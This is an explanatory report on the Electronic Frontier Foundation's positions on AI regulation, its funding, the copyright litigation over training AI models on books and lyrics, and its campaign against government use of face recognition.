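# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's positions on AI regulation, copyright and surveillance

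## What the Electronic Frontier Foundation is and how it approaches AI

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a US nonprofit based in San Francisco that defends privacy and free expression in the use of digital technology. It was founded in 1990, and its approach to AI reflects habits formed in earlier fights over encryption, copyright and police searches. Three of its positions on AI meet strong resistance. EFF holds that the US doctrine of fair use allows developers to train models on copyrighted works without permission, but many authors and publishers disagree. It wants governments to stop using face recognition, software that identifies people from a numerical template of the face, which many police forces consider useful. It also opposes requiring developers to get official permission before releasing an AI model, a requirement some researchers think is necessary to prevent a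 catastrophe.

### Founding and methods

EFF grew out of a March 1990 raid in which the US Secret Service seized computers from Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher of role-playing games. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Invention of Digital Civil Society* recounts that the government alleged an employee had used the publisher's bulletin board to post a document stolen from a telephone company, and that his forthcoming game book encouraged computer crime. The raid outraged users of such boards. On July 10, 1990, software developer Mitch Kapor and Grateful Dead lyricist John Perry Barlow announced the new foundation in Washington. The third founder was John Gilmore, an early employee of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. EFF backed the publisher's lawsuit, and in 1993 a federal judge found that the Secret Service had broken the law.

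Lawsuits are still the core of EFF's work. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, EFF sued federal agencies that year over access to government personnel records and challenged the network of number-plate cameras in San Jose, California. It also filed 46 amicus briefs, which are arguments submitted by someone who is not a party to a case. Its staff testify to legislatures and campaign for and against bills. Its programmers write free software. About 4 million people use Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks advertisers' trackers, and Certbot, a tool for encrypting websites, has issued more than 125 million certificates. EFF and the University of Nevada, Reno, also keep a public database of police surveillance equipment with more than 15,000 entries.

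Nicole Ozer is EFF's executive director. *Building Our Future Together* (Ozer, 2026) described her first weeks in the role that July. She succeeded Cindy Cohn, whose coming retirement Cory Doctorow's blog Pluralistic (2026) had noted in April. Cohn became known as the lead lawyer in the encryption case that EFF still draws on in its arguments about AI.

### Bernstein v. United States

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper on it with the source code, the program text that programmers write and read. The US government kept encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a State Department licence. Officials treated posting code on the internet as export, since foreigners could download it. The department told Bernstein that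 he needed a licence for the paper too, and gave up that claim only after he sued, with EFF's support, in 1995.

In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel decided the first of the case's two central questions, ruling that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She reasoned that a programming language is a language, and that people who know it read code to learn how a method works, much as people read equations or a musical score. In her view, the First Amendment still applied even though the same text can also make a machine do something.

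In December 1996 Patel ruled that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. A rule that speakers must get permission before publishing is a prior restraint, the form of censorship that US courts distrust most. The Supreme Court had allowed such schemes only if officials had to decide by a short deadline, a court could review the decision quickly, and the government had to go to court to justify a refusal. The export rules had none of these safeguards. The government then moved encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and in 1997 Patel struck down the new rules for the same reasons.

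In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her ruling two to one on narrower grounds. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to exchange scientific ideas, and that the rules gave officials unlimited discretion over who could publish. It said it was not holding that all software is expressive, and it did not address object code, the form that machines run and hardly anyone can read. The dissenting judge considered encryption code mainly a tool.

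Even that limited opinion stopped being precedent in September 1999, when the court withdrew it to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The Second Circuit also agreed in 2001 that code is speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government may regulate what code does.

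The slogan "code is speech" is sound law, but within narrower limits than EFF's retellings suggest. When the US government placed export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, EFF invoked the 1990s case and wrote that restrictions on AI models raise "the same constitutional and speech concerns", though it granted that the models "raise new questions". One large question is whether the case's reasoning covers trained models. A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no person can read as an account of a method, which makes it closer to the object code that the Ninth Circuit left aside than to Bernstein's program. The reasoning about prior restraint applies better, at least if a court first accepts that releasing a model is a kind of speech. A regime in which officials can block publication at will, with no published standard and no deadline, has the defects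 that Patel found in the export rules.

### The principles EFF applies to AI

EFF's first principle is to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself. EFF writes on its main page about AI that lawmakers should look at "who uses AI, what products they use, and how they use them". EFF draws this principle from the history of encryption regulation. In EFF's *Smart AI Policy Means Examining Its Real Harms and Benefits* (2026), Tori Noble, Katharine Trendacosta and Kit Walsh write that regulators who thought only about criminals' use of encryption did great harm to dissidents who relied on the same software. They consider language models general-purpose in the same way.

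A landlord might use a chatbot to rank applications for a flat, and the chatbot might mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A law regulating the use would forbid the landlord to discriminate and require him to explain refusals, whether he used this chatbot, another program or none. A law regulating the model would require the developer to test the chatbot for bias, or get approval, before releasing it. This would also burden novelists and chemists who use the same chatbot, and it would miss a landlord who discriminates using a spreadsheet. But it would apply to one company instead of many landlords, and it would take effect before any applicant was unfairly refused a flat.

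Rules on how AI is used can be strict. Noble, Trendacosta and Walsh want AI kept entirely out of decisions about whether the state arrests or deports a person, places a child in foster care, or denies someone disability payments or medical care. They do not think human review solves the problem. Such rules work less well against users the law cannot reach, such as a foreign gang that uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. EFF's answer in those cases is to make the targets more secure. Matthew Guariglia, a senior policy analyst at EFF, argued in written testimony for a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026) that hardening insecure government systems can deal with the new security risks, and that limits on which models companies may release are unnecessary.

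EFF also wants lawmakers to try the laws they already have and to write new rules only for documented harms. *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical*, EFF's 2023 guide to judging bills, turns these principles into two questions for a bill's supporters: if an existing rule has failed elsewhere, why would it work better against the misuse of generative AI, and is the harm documented or still speculative? As an example of legislating for speculative harms, the guide cites the alarm over social media and mental health, where it found little research to support the worry and therefore little to guide a remedy.

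This standard suits many small harms, such as wrongful arrests or refused benefits, because the early cases provide evidence for a law that prevents later ones. It works poorly for rare, enormous harms, where the first documented case may be the disaster itself. EFF does not always apply the standard strictly. Noble and her colleagues say that thinking ahead about bad uses helps to spot risks, and EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations".

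EFF prefers a general law on personal data to one about AI, because a rule confined to AI would leave the same records open to every other kind of software. It asks for a privacy statute that covers all corporate surveillance, and for an end to the "data broker loophole", through which agencies buy information that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Guariglia urged Congress to close that loophole by passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House had approved in 2024 by 219 votes to 199.

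The last principle is about competition. Complying with a rule costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but only the large one can easily afford it, so a strict rule can protect the companies it is aimed at. EFF raises this point about requirements to pay for training data and to get permission to release models. It also says that less biased models will come only if new developers have room to build them. This is more a hope than a finding, because a newcomer that trains on the same internet text may well reproduce the same biases.

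### Funding and the charge of industry influence

Several of these principles suit technology companies, and critics have long said that this is no accident. During the fight over two US copyright bills in 2011 and 2012, supporters of the bills called EFF and its allies "Google fronts". WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange made a similar accusation in 2014, when The Register (2014) reported that a single court payout had provided more than half of EFF's income for a year. The journalist Yasha Levine made the fullest version of the accusation in the magazine *The Baffler*. According to the text reproduced in Stare Into the Lights My Pretties' *The story of how the Electronic Frontiers Foundation became so EFF'd up*, EFF received "millions" from Google and Facebook in gifts and court payouts, plus at least $1.2 million from the foundation of Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

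EFF describes its funding very differently. Guariglia told Congress in June 2026 that EFF is funded primarily by more than 30,000 dues-paying members, that donations under $10,000 make up more than 80% of "that funding", and that corporate sponsors supply less than 5% of the total. The table compares these claims with EFF's accounts for three years: 2011, from its *Statement of Activities* (2014); 2014, from its *Statement of Activities* (2015); and the year to June 2024, from its *Annual Report 2024*. Percentages are shares of total income.

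| Year | Total income | Corporate contributions | Part directed by customers or employees | Court awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $6.4m | $0.49m (7.7%) | $0.35m | $0.21m (3.3%) |
| 2014 | $14.6m | $4.37m (30.0%) | $3.79m | $1.30m (8.9%) |
| 2024 | $33.2m | $0.89m (2.7%) | $0.66m | $6.05m (18.3%) |

The claim about corporate sponsors holds for 2024 by a wide margin. It would have been false in 2014, because most of the corporate money that year came through Humble Bundle, an online shop whose customers choose how much of the price of a bundle of games goes to charity. Without Humble Bundle, the corporate share was 4%. Techdirt's *EFF Condemns Google For Circumventing Safari Privacy Protections* (2012) did not find Google among the corporate donors in EFF's latest accounts at the time.

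The description of the members fits less well. Memberships brought in $4.0 million in the year to June 2024, or 12% of income, according to EFF's *Financial Statements* (2025). The auditors attribute another 29% to one person's bequest. All individual giving came to 58% of income, close to the 60% that EFF's fundraising page gives for another year. Gifts under $10,000 made up 30% of individual giving, or 76% excluding bequests. The figure of 80% may be right for a more typical year, or for members' gifts alone, but it does not describe EFF's income in 2024.

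The critics have a stronger point about court awards, which the 5% figure leaves out. When a settlement is too small to divide among millions of victims, a US court can send the money to charities working on the same problem, a practice called *cy pres*. The defendant often has a say in which charities receive it. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026) upheld a $62 million settlement over Google's tracking of users who had switched tracking off. Google and the plaintiffs had proposed the 21 recipients, who share about $42.6 million, and MediaPost's *Judge Approves Google $62 Million Location Privacy Settlement* lists EFF among them. The court did not order an equal split, but one would give each recipient about $2 million, or about 9% of the $21.6 million in revenue that 990finder's *Electronic Frontier Foundation Inc* records for EFF in the year to June 2025.

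A company that helps pick the recipients has a reason to prefer mild critics, which gives charities that hope to be picked a reason to soften their criticism. Still, the sums vary greatly and often come from cases that don't involve technology firms. Nearly all of the 2024 awards came from a case against Wells Fargo, a bank. The Register's "more than half" doesn't match 2011 or 2014, so it would have to be based on another year. Gifts from technology founders' foundations, like Brin's, also aren't counted in the corporate line. In 2024, money from all foundations came to about 6% of income.

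EFF denies that money buys its views. In its donor policy, it calls itself "fiercely independent of any donor influence" and says it has turned down support that would compromise its values. A staff member who posts as evacide told a critic that anyone who wanted to lobby for Google would go and work there for a much higher salary. Neither statement proves that EFF is independent, but EFF's accounts offer little evidence that Google or Facebook pays for its positions today.

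Levine's deeper argument, which does not depend on money, is that EFF absorbed the internet industry's view that the state threatens privacy and companies do not. The interview programme This Is Hell! summarised him as saying that EFF "completely recedes from view" when the spying is private. This is wrong about EFF's present work. EFF condemned Google in 2012 for getting around the privacy settings of Apple's Safari browser, and since 2024 its browser extension, Privacy Badger, has by default opted users out of Google's advertising system, Privacy Sandbox. On AI, EFF asks for a privacy law that would bind every company that collects personal data, and it opposes the complete federal override of state AI laws that parts of the industry have sought. Levine's suspicion is more plausible on training data and the release of models, where EFF and the largest developers want much the same thing.

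## Copyright and the training of AI models

To train a language model, a developer copies a large amount of text and adjusts the model's numbers until it predicts that text well. Much of the text is copyrighted, and US law generally requires permission to copy it. EFF argues that fair use makes permission unnecessary for training. Two trial judges in California broadly agreed in June 2025, but their reasoning conflicted. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against a developer that had set out to compete with the company whose work it copied.

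### The four factors

US courts decide fair use by weighing four factors. The law firm Reed Smith explains in *When Standards Become Law, Fair Use Kicks In* that no single factor is decisive. Suppose a developer copies an entire recent romance novel into the training set of a commercial chatbot.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Copying is easier to defend when it is transformative, meaning it serves a new purpose or gives the work a new character. The novelist wrote to entertain readers, and the developer copies to teach a model how language works. That difference in purpose favours the developer, although the chatbot makes money and may later write romances too. The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the novelist, because copyright protects fiction more strongly than factual writing. The third factor is how much the developer took. Taking the whole book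 usually counts against fair use, but a court may excuse it if the purpose required it and little of the text reaches the public.

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the novel. If the chatbot reproduces chapters on request, readers don't need to buy the book, and the developer will probably lose. If it doesn't, the novelist can still argue that she lost the fee the developer might have paid for a copyright licence, and that she will lose readers who choose the chatbot's romances over hers. The outcome of most of the litigation depends on whether the law counts those losses.

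### EFF's argument and the search-engine comparison

EFF argues that training extracts statistical patterns from texts, much as a search engine builds an index, and that courts have long held copying for such purposes to be transformative. In its view, the only market harm that weighs against fair use is substitution, where people take the copy in place of the original, so competition from new works does not count. It also argues that requiring copyright licences would entrench the richest companies and do little for working artists. A court could doubt that prediction and still accept the legal argument.

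US courts have let search engines copy images to index them, let Google scan whole books so that people could search inside them, and let a company store student essays to detect plagiarism. EFF argued in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026) that training AI models belongs to the same line of precedent, and that requiring permission to analyse texts would also endanger research that mines scientific papers for data.

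The comparison with a search index fits how developers copy works better than it fits what the copying makes possible. An index sends readers to the book, whereas a language model can write something that they read instead. The US Copyright Office addressed this difference in a May 2025 draft report on AI training, which does not bind courts. The Office accepted that training a general model on a large, varied dataset will often be transformative, but said that how transformative it is depends on what the finished model does. It also considered copying entire works harder to justify for AI than for Google's book search.

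Music publishers add that the Supreme Court tightened the fair use test in 2023, when it held that Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, as used in a magazine, shared the purpose of the photograph it was based on. EFF answers that the justices reaffirmed their earlier fair use rulings in the same opinion. The case compared two specific pictures, so it offers limited help in judging a model trained on millions of works.

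### *Bartz v. Anthropic* and the pirated books

Judge William Alsup accepted most of EFF's legal argument in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors against the company that makes the Claude models. He called training "quintessentially transformative". The authors argued that Claude would help people write competing books, which he compared to complaining that schools teach children to write well. EFF welcomed his view that copyright owners cannot expect to control new works that merely emulate their themes, grammar or style.

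Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and kept them as a permanent library, including books it decided not to use for training. Later it bought millions of printed books and scanned them. Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use but the pirate library was not, a split that Techdirt summarised in *Judge Alsup* (2025). US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, so a class action over hundreds of thousands of books could have cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The deal settled past claims but did not give Anthropic a copyright licence for future training.

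EFF has written that it "disagrees with other parts of the decision", without saying which. Its position in a later case, *In re Mosaic*, suggests that it means the treatment of pirated copies. In that case, authors are suing the software company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML for training on Books3, a collection of pirated books. EFF, which some critics accuse of serving the technology industry, entered the case jointly with Chamber of Progress, a group that represents that industry. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), the two groups argue that the source of a copy should not matter if the purpose of copying is transformative. They note that Alsup voiced "doubts" that anyone could ever justify copies from pirate sites, but expressly did not decide the case on that rule. They use an example from a leading treatise, in which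 an undercover reporter lies to obtain a politician's private papers, and argue that the public should not lose the story because of the lie.

The example shows why an unlawful source should not decide every case, but it is a poor comparison for these books. Most of them were on sale, and Anthropic eventually bought them in bulk, whereas nobody can buy a politician's private papers. Buying a copy is also a much smaller burden than negotiating a copyright licence. EFF and Chamber of Progress blur this difference when they warn that a rule on sources would force developers to negotiate with the owners of all kinds of web pages. The warning is more convincing for Common Crawl, a free web archive of more than 9.5 petabytes, because no developer could check which of its pages contain material that someone else posted unlawfully.

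Judges have not settled the point. Authors suing Meta in a parallel case argued in their *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that piracy cannot be fair use as a matter of law. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, writing that calling a download piracy "begs the question" because the purpose of fair use analysis is to find out whether the copying was unlawful. The Copyright Office took the view that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against a developer but not decide the case. Judge Charles Breyer is due to hear the *Mosaic* motions on December 18, 2026, according to *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases.

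### *Kadrey v. Meta* and market dilution

Chhabria's ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* came two days after Alsup's, from the same court. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for the developer, but unlike Alsup, he thought most developers in Meta's position should lose. He wrote that "in many circumstances it will be illegal" to train generative models on protected works without permission.

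His reason was market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm the market for original works by competing with them in bulk, even without copying them. A model can produce romance novels in any quantity at almost no cost, so human romance writers may lose readers even if the new books copy none of their sentences. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce countless competing books. Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered no evidence of dilution. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* described the theory as a potential path for future plaintiffs. The Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory weeks earlier. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, as Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

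EFF wrote that the decision "bungles the fair use analysis" and set out its objections in *Concord v. Anthropic*, where three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, are suing over the lyrics of 499 songs. The publishers argue that every AI-made song on a service such as Spotify draws listeners from songs by people, which shrinks the publishers' share of the royalties. EFF replied in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in April, that copyright covers only an author's original expression, not a style, a trope or the idea of a love story. It argued that losing customers to a new song in the same style is therefore not a harm that copyright law recognises.

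In *Mosaic*, EFF and Chamber of Progress give the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the Bridgerton romances. Suppose someone uses a model trained on one of her novels, among millions of other works, to write new romances that her fans buy. If the new books are not substantially similar to hers, she cannot stop them or claim a share of the proceeds. They also cite the novelist Naomi Novik, who learned her craft by writing fan fiction and later published fantasy novels that compete with the books she learned from.

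EFF is right that Quinn cannot forbid rival romances. But she would be suing over the developer's copy of her own book, and fair use is the developer's defense for making that copy. The statute requires courts to consider the effect on "the potential market for or value of" the copied work, and it does not require the harm to come from a similar text. Novik's case is also different because reading a book does not copy it, so she needed no defense for learning from one.

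EFF's objection about causation is harder to answer. Under the Warhol decision, courts must examine the specific use in dispute, which here is building a general-purpose model. EFF argues that what customers later write with the model is a separate matter. Removing one novel from the training set would hardly change what the model can write. Under the fourth fair use factor, however, courts also consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way. It is therefore fairer to compare a model trained on thousands of copyrighted romances with one trained on none, and plaintiffs would have to show how much the difference costs them.

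Authors Alliance, in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025), warned that Chhabria's logic could also rule out parody and criticism. That seems overstated, because his theory depends on far more output than parodists produce. The group's stronger complaint is that Chhabria treated copyright holders, working authors and future authors as if they had the same interests.

On October 21, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee, who is hearing *Concord*, said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, as Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. On November 4 a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over another 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend, Law360 wrote in *Anthropic And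 CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Lee appears not to have ruled on fair use by early December.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Ross Intelligence, the developer that lost on appeal, was a start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but Westlaw, the research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds copyrighted headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. The ABA Journal reported that Ross asked for a copyright licence and that Westlaw refused because Ross was a competitor.

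Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. So Ross's system learned partly from the editors' judgement about which passage answers which question, though it never showed users a headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and Ross closed the following year. EFF blames the lawsuit for shutting down a rival that might have made the law easier to find.

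In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. The second and third fair-use factors favoured Ross, but he gave more weight to the first and fourth. The Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised against Westlaw and hoped to replace it, and some law firms had switched. She described Ross's use as "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026) because training was only a step towards a product with the same purpose.

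The ruling damages EFF's third premise. EFF wants courts to ask whether the output is similar enough to the original to replace it, and nothing that Ross showed its users came from Westlaw's editors. The Third Circuit instead looked at whether Ross's product competed with Westlaw. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, drew the lesson for generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). But the decision does not adopt market dilution. Ross copied from one company to replace that company's service, whereas a chatbot developer copies from millions of authors for a product with many uses. The court also stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

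The ruling has critics even on its own facts. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objected that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to state an idea. On December 2 the full Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers plan to ask the Supreme Court to take it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

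The case also exposed a disagreement over whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. Bibas held that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough", as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) reported. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count that market. EFF explains that the copier in any fair use case could have paid a fee, so counting unpaid fees would make every plaintiff win the fourth factor. This reasoning is sound where nobody sells such licenses, but it becomes less persuasive as publishers sign deals with AI companies. The Copyright Office would count lost fees wherever a working licensing market exists.

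### Does AI output replace the originals?

Models sometimes reproduce books, but rarely whole ones. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested openly available models on titles from Books3. They found that one of Meta's models had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the largest models had not memorised most of the other books. EFF and Chamber of Progress tell the *Mosaic* court that large models are unlikely to produce infringing works, but the research they cite is about images. In *Concord*, Anthropic blames users for any lyrics that Claude repeats, as PayAuthors reported in *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

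Dilution is a more serious threat to writers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked trained writers and AI models to imitate 50 well-known authors in short excerpts. Expert readers strongly preferred the human versions when the models worked from instructions alone. After the researchers trained a model further on an author's complete works, at a typical cost of $81 per author, the experts preferred the AI versions. This supports Chhabria on dilution, for which the plaintiffs in his case had no evidence, because it ties the ability to compete to the copying of particular books. But the study tested excerpts of up to 450 words and did not measure sales, and most of these lawsuits concern general training, which is a different use from extra training on a single author.

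EFF cites history in response to predictions that AI will ruin creative industries. In the 1970s, Hollywood said the video recorder would destroy it, but video rentals became a large business. Portrait painters feared the camera but later sold photographic copies of their paintings. These cases justify caution about predictions, but neither machine needed copies of existing works to function. EFF accepts that AI may put people out of work and wants labour protections to address this. Such protections would help an employed illustrator more than a novelist who lives on royalties.

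### Do copyright licences concentrate the market?

EFF's economic argument is strongest for models trained on the open web. In *Concord*, EFF cites a Mozilla Foundation study that found that at least 64% of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used data from Common Crawl. A small nonprofit assembled that archive, and no small developer could find and pay everyone whose pages are in it. EFF also quotes the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, which said in 2023 that the need for data "may impact the ability of new players to enter the market". That warning is not evidence that copyright licences have had this effect.

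Books are easier to license, because publishers hold the rights to many titles at once, but they could still be expensive. At the rate of the *Bartz* settlement, the nearly 200,000 books in Books3 would cost about $600 million, although damages for piracy are a poor guide to what a willing publisher would charge. A company that already spends billions on computing could pay that much, unlike a university. EFF therefore fears that private settlements and deals will favour the richest early entrants. Those companies are fighting in court to avoid paying, but this doesn't contradict EFF's general point about compliance costs.

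Small developers can instead train models on public-domain and openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), assembled eight terabytes of it and trained two models that performed about as well as Meta's models of the same size from 2023. So useful models are possible without fair use or paid permissions, though these two were small and about two years behind. The price of computing also keeps most newcomers from building frontier models, whatever the copyright rules are.

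The claim that payments would not reach artists rests mainly on evidence from the music business. EFF points out that the major record labels received a combined 18% of Spotify and that musicians rarely benefited. Its adviser Cory Doctorow compares giving creators new rights to giving a bullied child more lunch money for the bully to take. The *Bartz* settlement is a partial counterexample, since authors are entitled to a share of the money for their books. Contracts will decide how much of any future fee a writer keeps, and a novelist with only one possible publisher has little power to negotiate better terms.

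*Ross* is EFF's best evidence that copyright can protect an incumbent, but Westlaw blocked its rival by refusing to license its work at any price. EFF prefers to address market concentration through stronger antitrust enforcement. Congress could also create a compulsory licence, like the one that lets any musician record a cover version for a fee set by law. Owners could no longer shut out rivals but would still be paid, though a small developer would have to find the money for the fee.

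## Face recognition, automated decisions and government surveillance

EFF wants governments to stop using face recognition altogether, even for purposes most people would approve of, such as identifying a murderer from camera footage. It does not ask for the same ban on companies. It opposes police use partly because the software's mistakes have put innocent people in jail, and partly because it believes a government able to identify anyone in public would be dangerous even if the software never made a mistake.

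### How a police face search works

Suppose a shop camera records a thief, and a detective uploads a still from the footage, called the probe image, to a face recognition system. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), most systems then follow three steps. The software finds the face in the picture, turns its features into a numerical template (a faceprint), and compares that template with others, giving each pair a similarity score. Unlocking a phone requires one comparison, with the owner's faceprint, while the detective's search may require millions, one for each person in a gallery of mugshots or driving-licence photos. The search returns a list of candidates ranked by score.

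The operator can set a threshold, the lowest score that puts someone on the list. A high threshold keeps more innocent people off the list but makes the search more likely to miss the thief. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these systems, uses a threshold of zero when it simulates investigative searches. With that setting, the software returns the closest faces in the gallery even if the thief is not in it and every candidate is innocent. A high score also doesn't mean that the top candidate is probably the thief, because NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match.

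Large galleries make this worse. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search of 12 million people will produce about 12 false matches. Those 12 people will look a lot like the thief, so a detective or a witness may not notice the mistake.

### A ban for governments and consent for companies

EFF wants to ban government agencies from using face recognition or buying the results from a company. The ban would cover airports as well as police stations. EFF accepts a few narrow exceptions, such as software that blurs faces in police footage before release.

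EFF would require companies to get a person's written consent before making a faceprint. A company could not sell the faceprint, keep it longer than necessary, or charge more to customers who refuse. People could sue a company that violated their rights. EFF's model is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, under which Facebook agreed to pay $650 million for making faceprints of its users without consent.

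EFF says companies should be treated differently from governments because some private uses of face recognition are harmless or helpful, like unlocking a phone, and because critics need to use the software to expose its flaws. It therefore declined to support the part of Portland, Oregon's 2020 law that banned private use in places such as shops and cafés. Other campaigners want such a ban, including the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, which called for one in a statement published in Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026).

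The two approaches differ less in practice than they seem to. A supermarket cannot get written consent from everyone who walks in, so EFF's rule would stop it from scanning the crowd. Camera glasses are a harder case, because a wearer can scan strangers who don't know it is happening and so cannot sue. In June 2026, Quintin reported in *Move Fast, Surveil Things* that EFF's technologists had confirmed that the app for Meta's glasses contained face recognition code, though this does not prove that anyone has used it on strangers.

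### From moratoriums to the ICE bill

In early 2019, EFF supported bills in Washington State and Massachusetts to suspend government use of face recognition. Those moratoriums could have ended if lawmakers found that the technology did not affect racial groups unequally. At the same time, EFF backed a permanent ban in San Francisco, which became the first major US city to pass one that year. EFF then launched its About Face campaign, which gives residents model legislation and helps them prepare for meetings with local officials. In that campaign, EFF dropped the condition in the state bills and said that face surveillance must stop even if the unequal error rates were fixed.

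By May 2022, EFF counted 17 local bans, and the number has since passed 20. Congress has been less receptive. Democrats first introduced a federal moratorium in 2020 and have reintroduced it several times, most recently in September 2026. IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026) lists EFF among the bill's supporters. The bill would stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress passed a law allowing it, keep unlawfully collected matches out of court, and tie some police grants to similar local moratoriums. Security Sales & Integration's *Federal Ban on Facial Recognition Reintroduced; SIA Opposes, Speaks Out* reported that the Security Industry Association, a trade group, opposed an earlier version.

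A narrower bill from February 2026 is officially titled the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, though EFF has also called it the "ICE Out of My Face Act". It would ban Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and some local police who work with them from using face recognition, and would make them delete the data they have collected. The bill has not left committee. Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, lists nothing after the Senate version's referral to the homeland security committee, and Congress Docket's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) shows the House version stopping at a subcommittee on February 5.

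### Errors and wrongful arrests

Face recognition has become very accurate on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports error rates of about one in 1,000 in NIST's evaluations, depending on conditions, but much lower accuracy on surveillance images. NIST now tests searches against a gallery of 12 million people. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) said in August that it had cut its errors in NIST's border test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

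The best-known figure on racial bias comes from a 2019 NIST study, which found 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). That figure comes from one-to-one matching, so it does not measure how often a police search accuses the wrong person. Newer tests still find gaps. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 government-sponsored study in which some systems using older methods detected 99.7% of lighter-skinned faces but only about 76% of darker-skinned ones. Failing to detect a face is more likely to let a suspect go than to accuse someone innocent, so this result adds little to the case about wrongful arrests.

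The arrests are better evidence. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by ACLU lawyers Yu and Wessler, describes the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail for bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Someone on an email list of investigators had run a bank's security photo through face recognition and sent back her name. The detectives compared the pictures themselves, thought the two women looked alike, and did not check where Williams had been. In another case, New York police arrested a man eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than their suspect. Most of the 15 people are Black.

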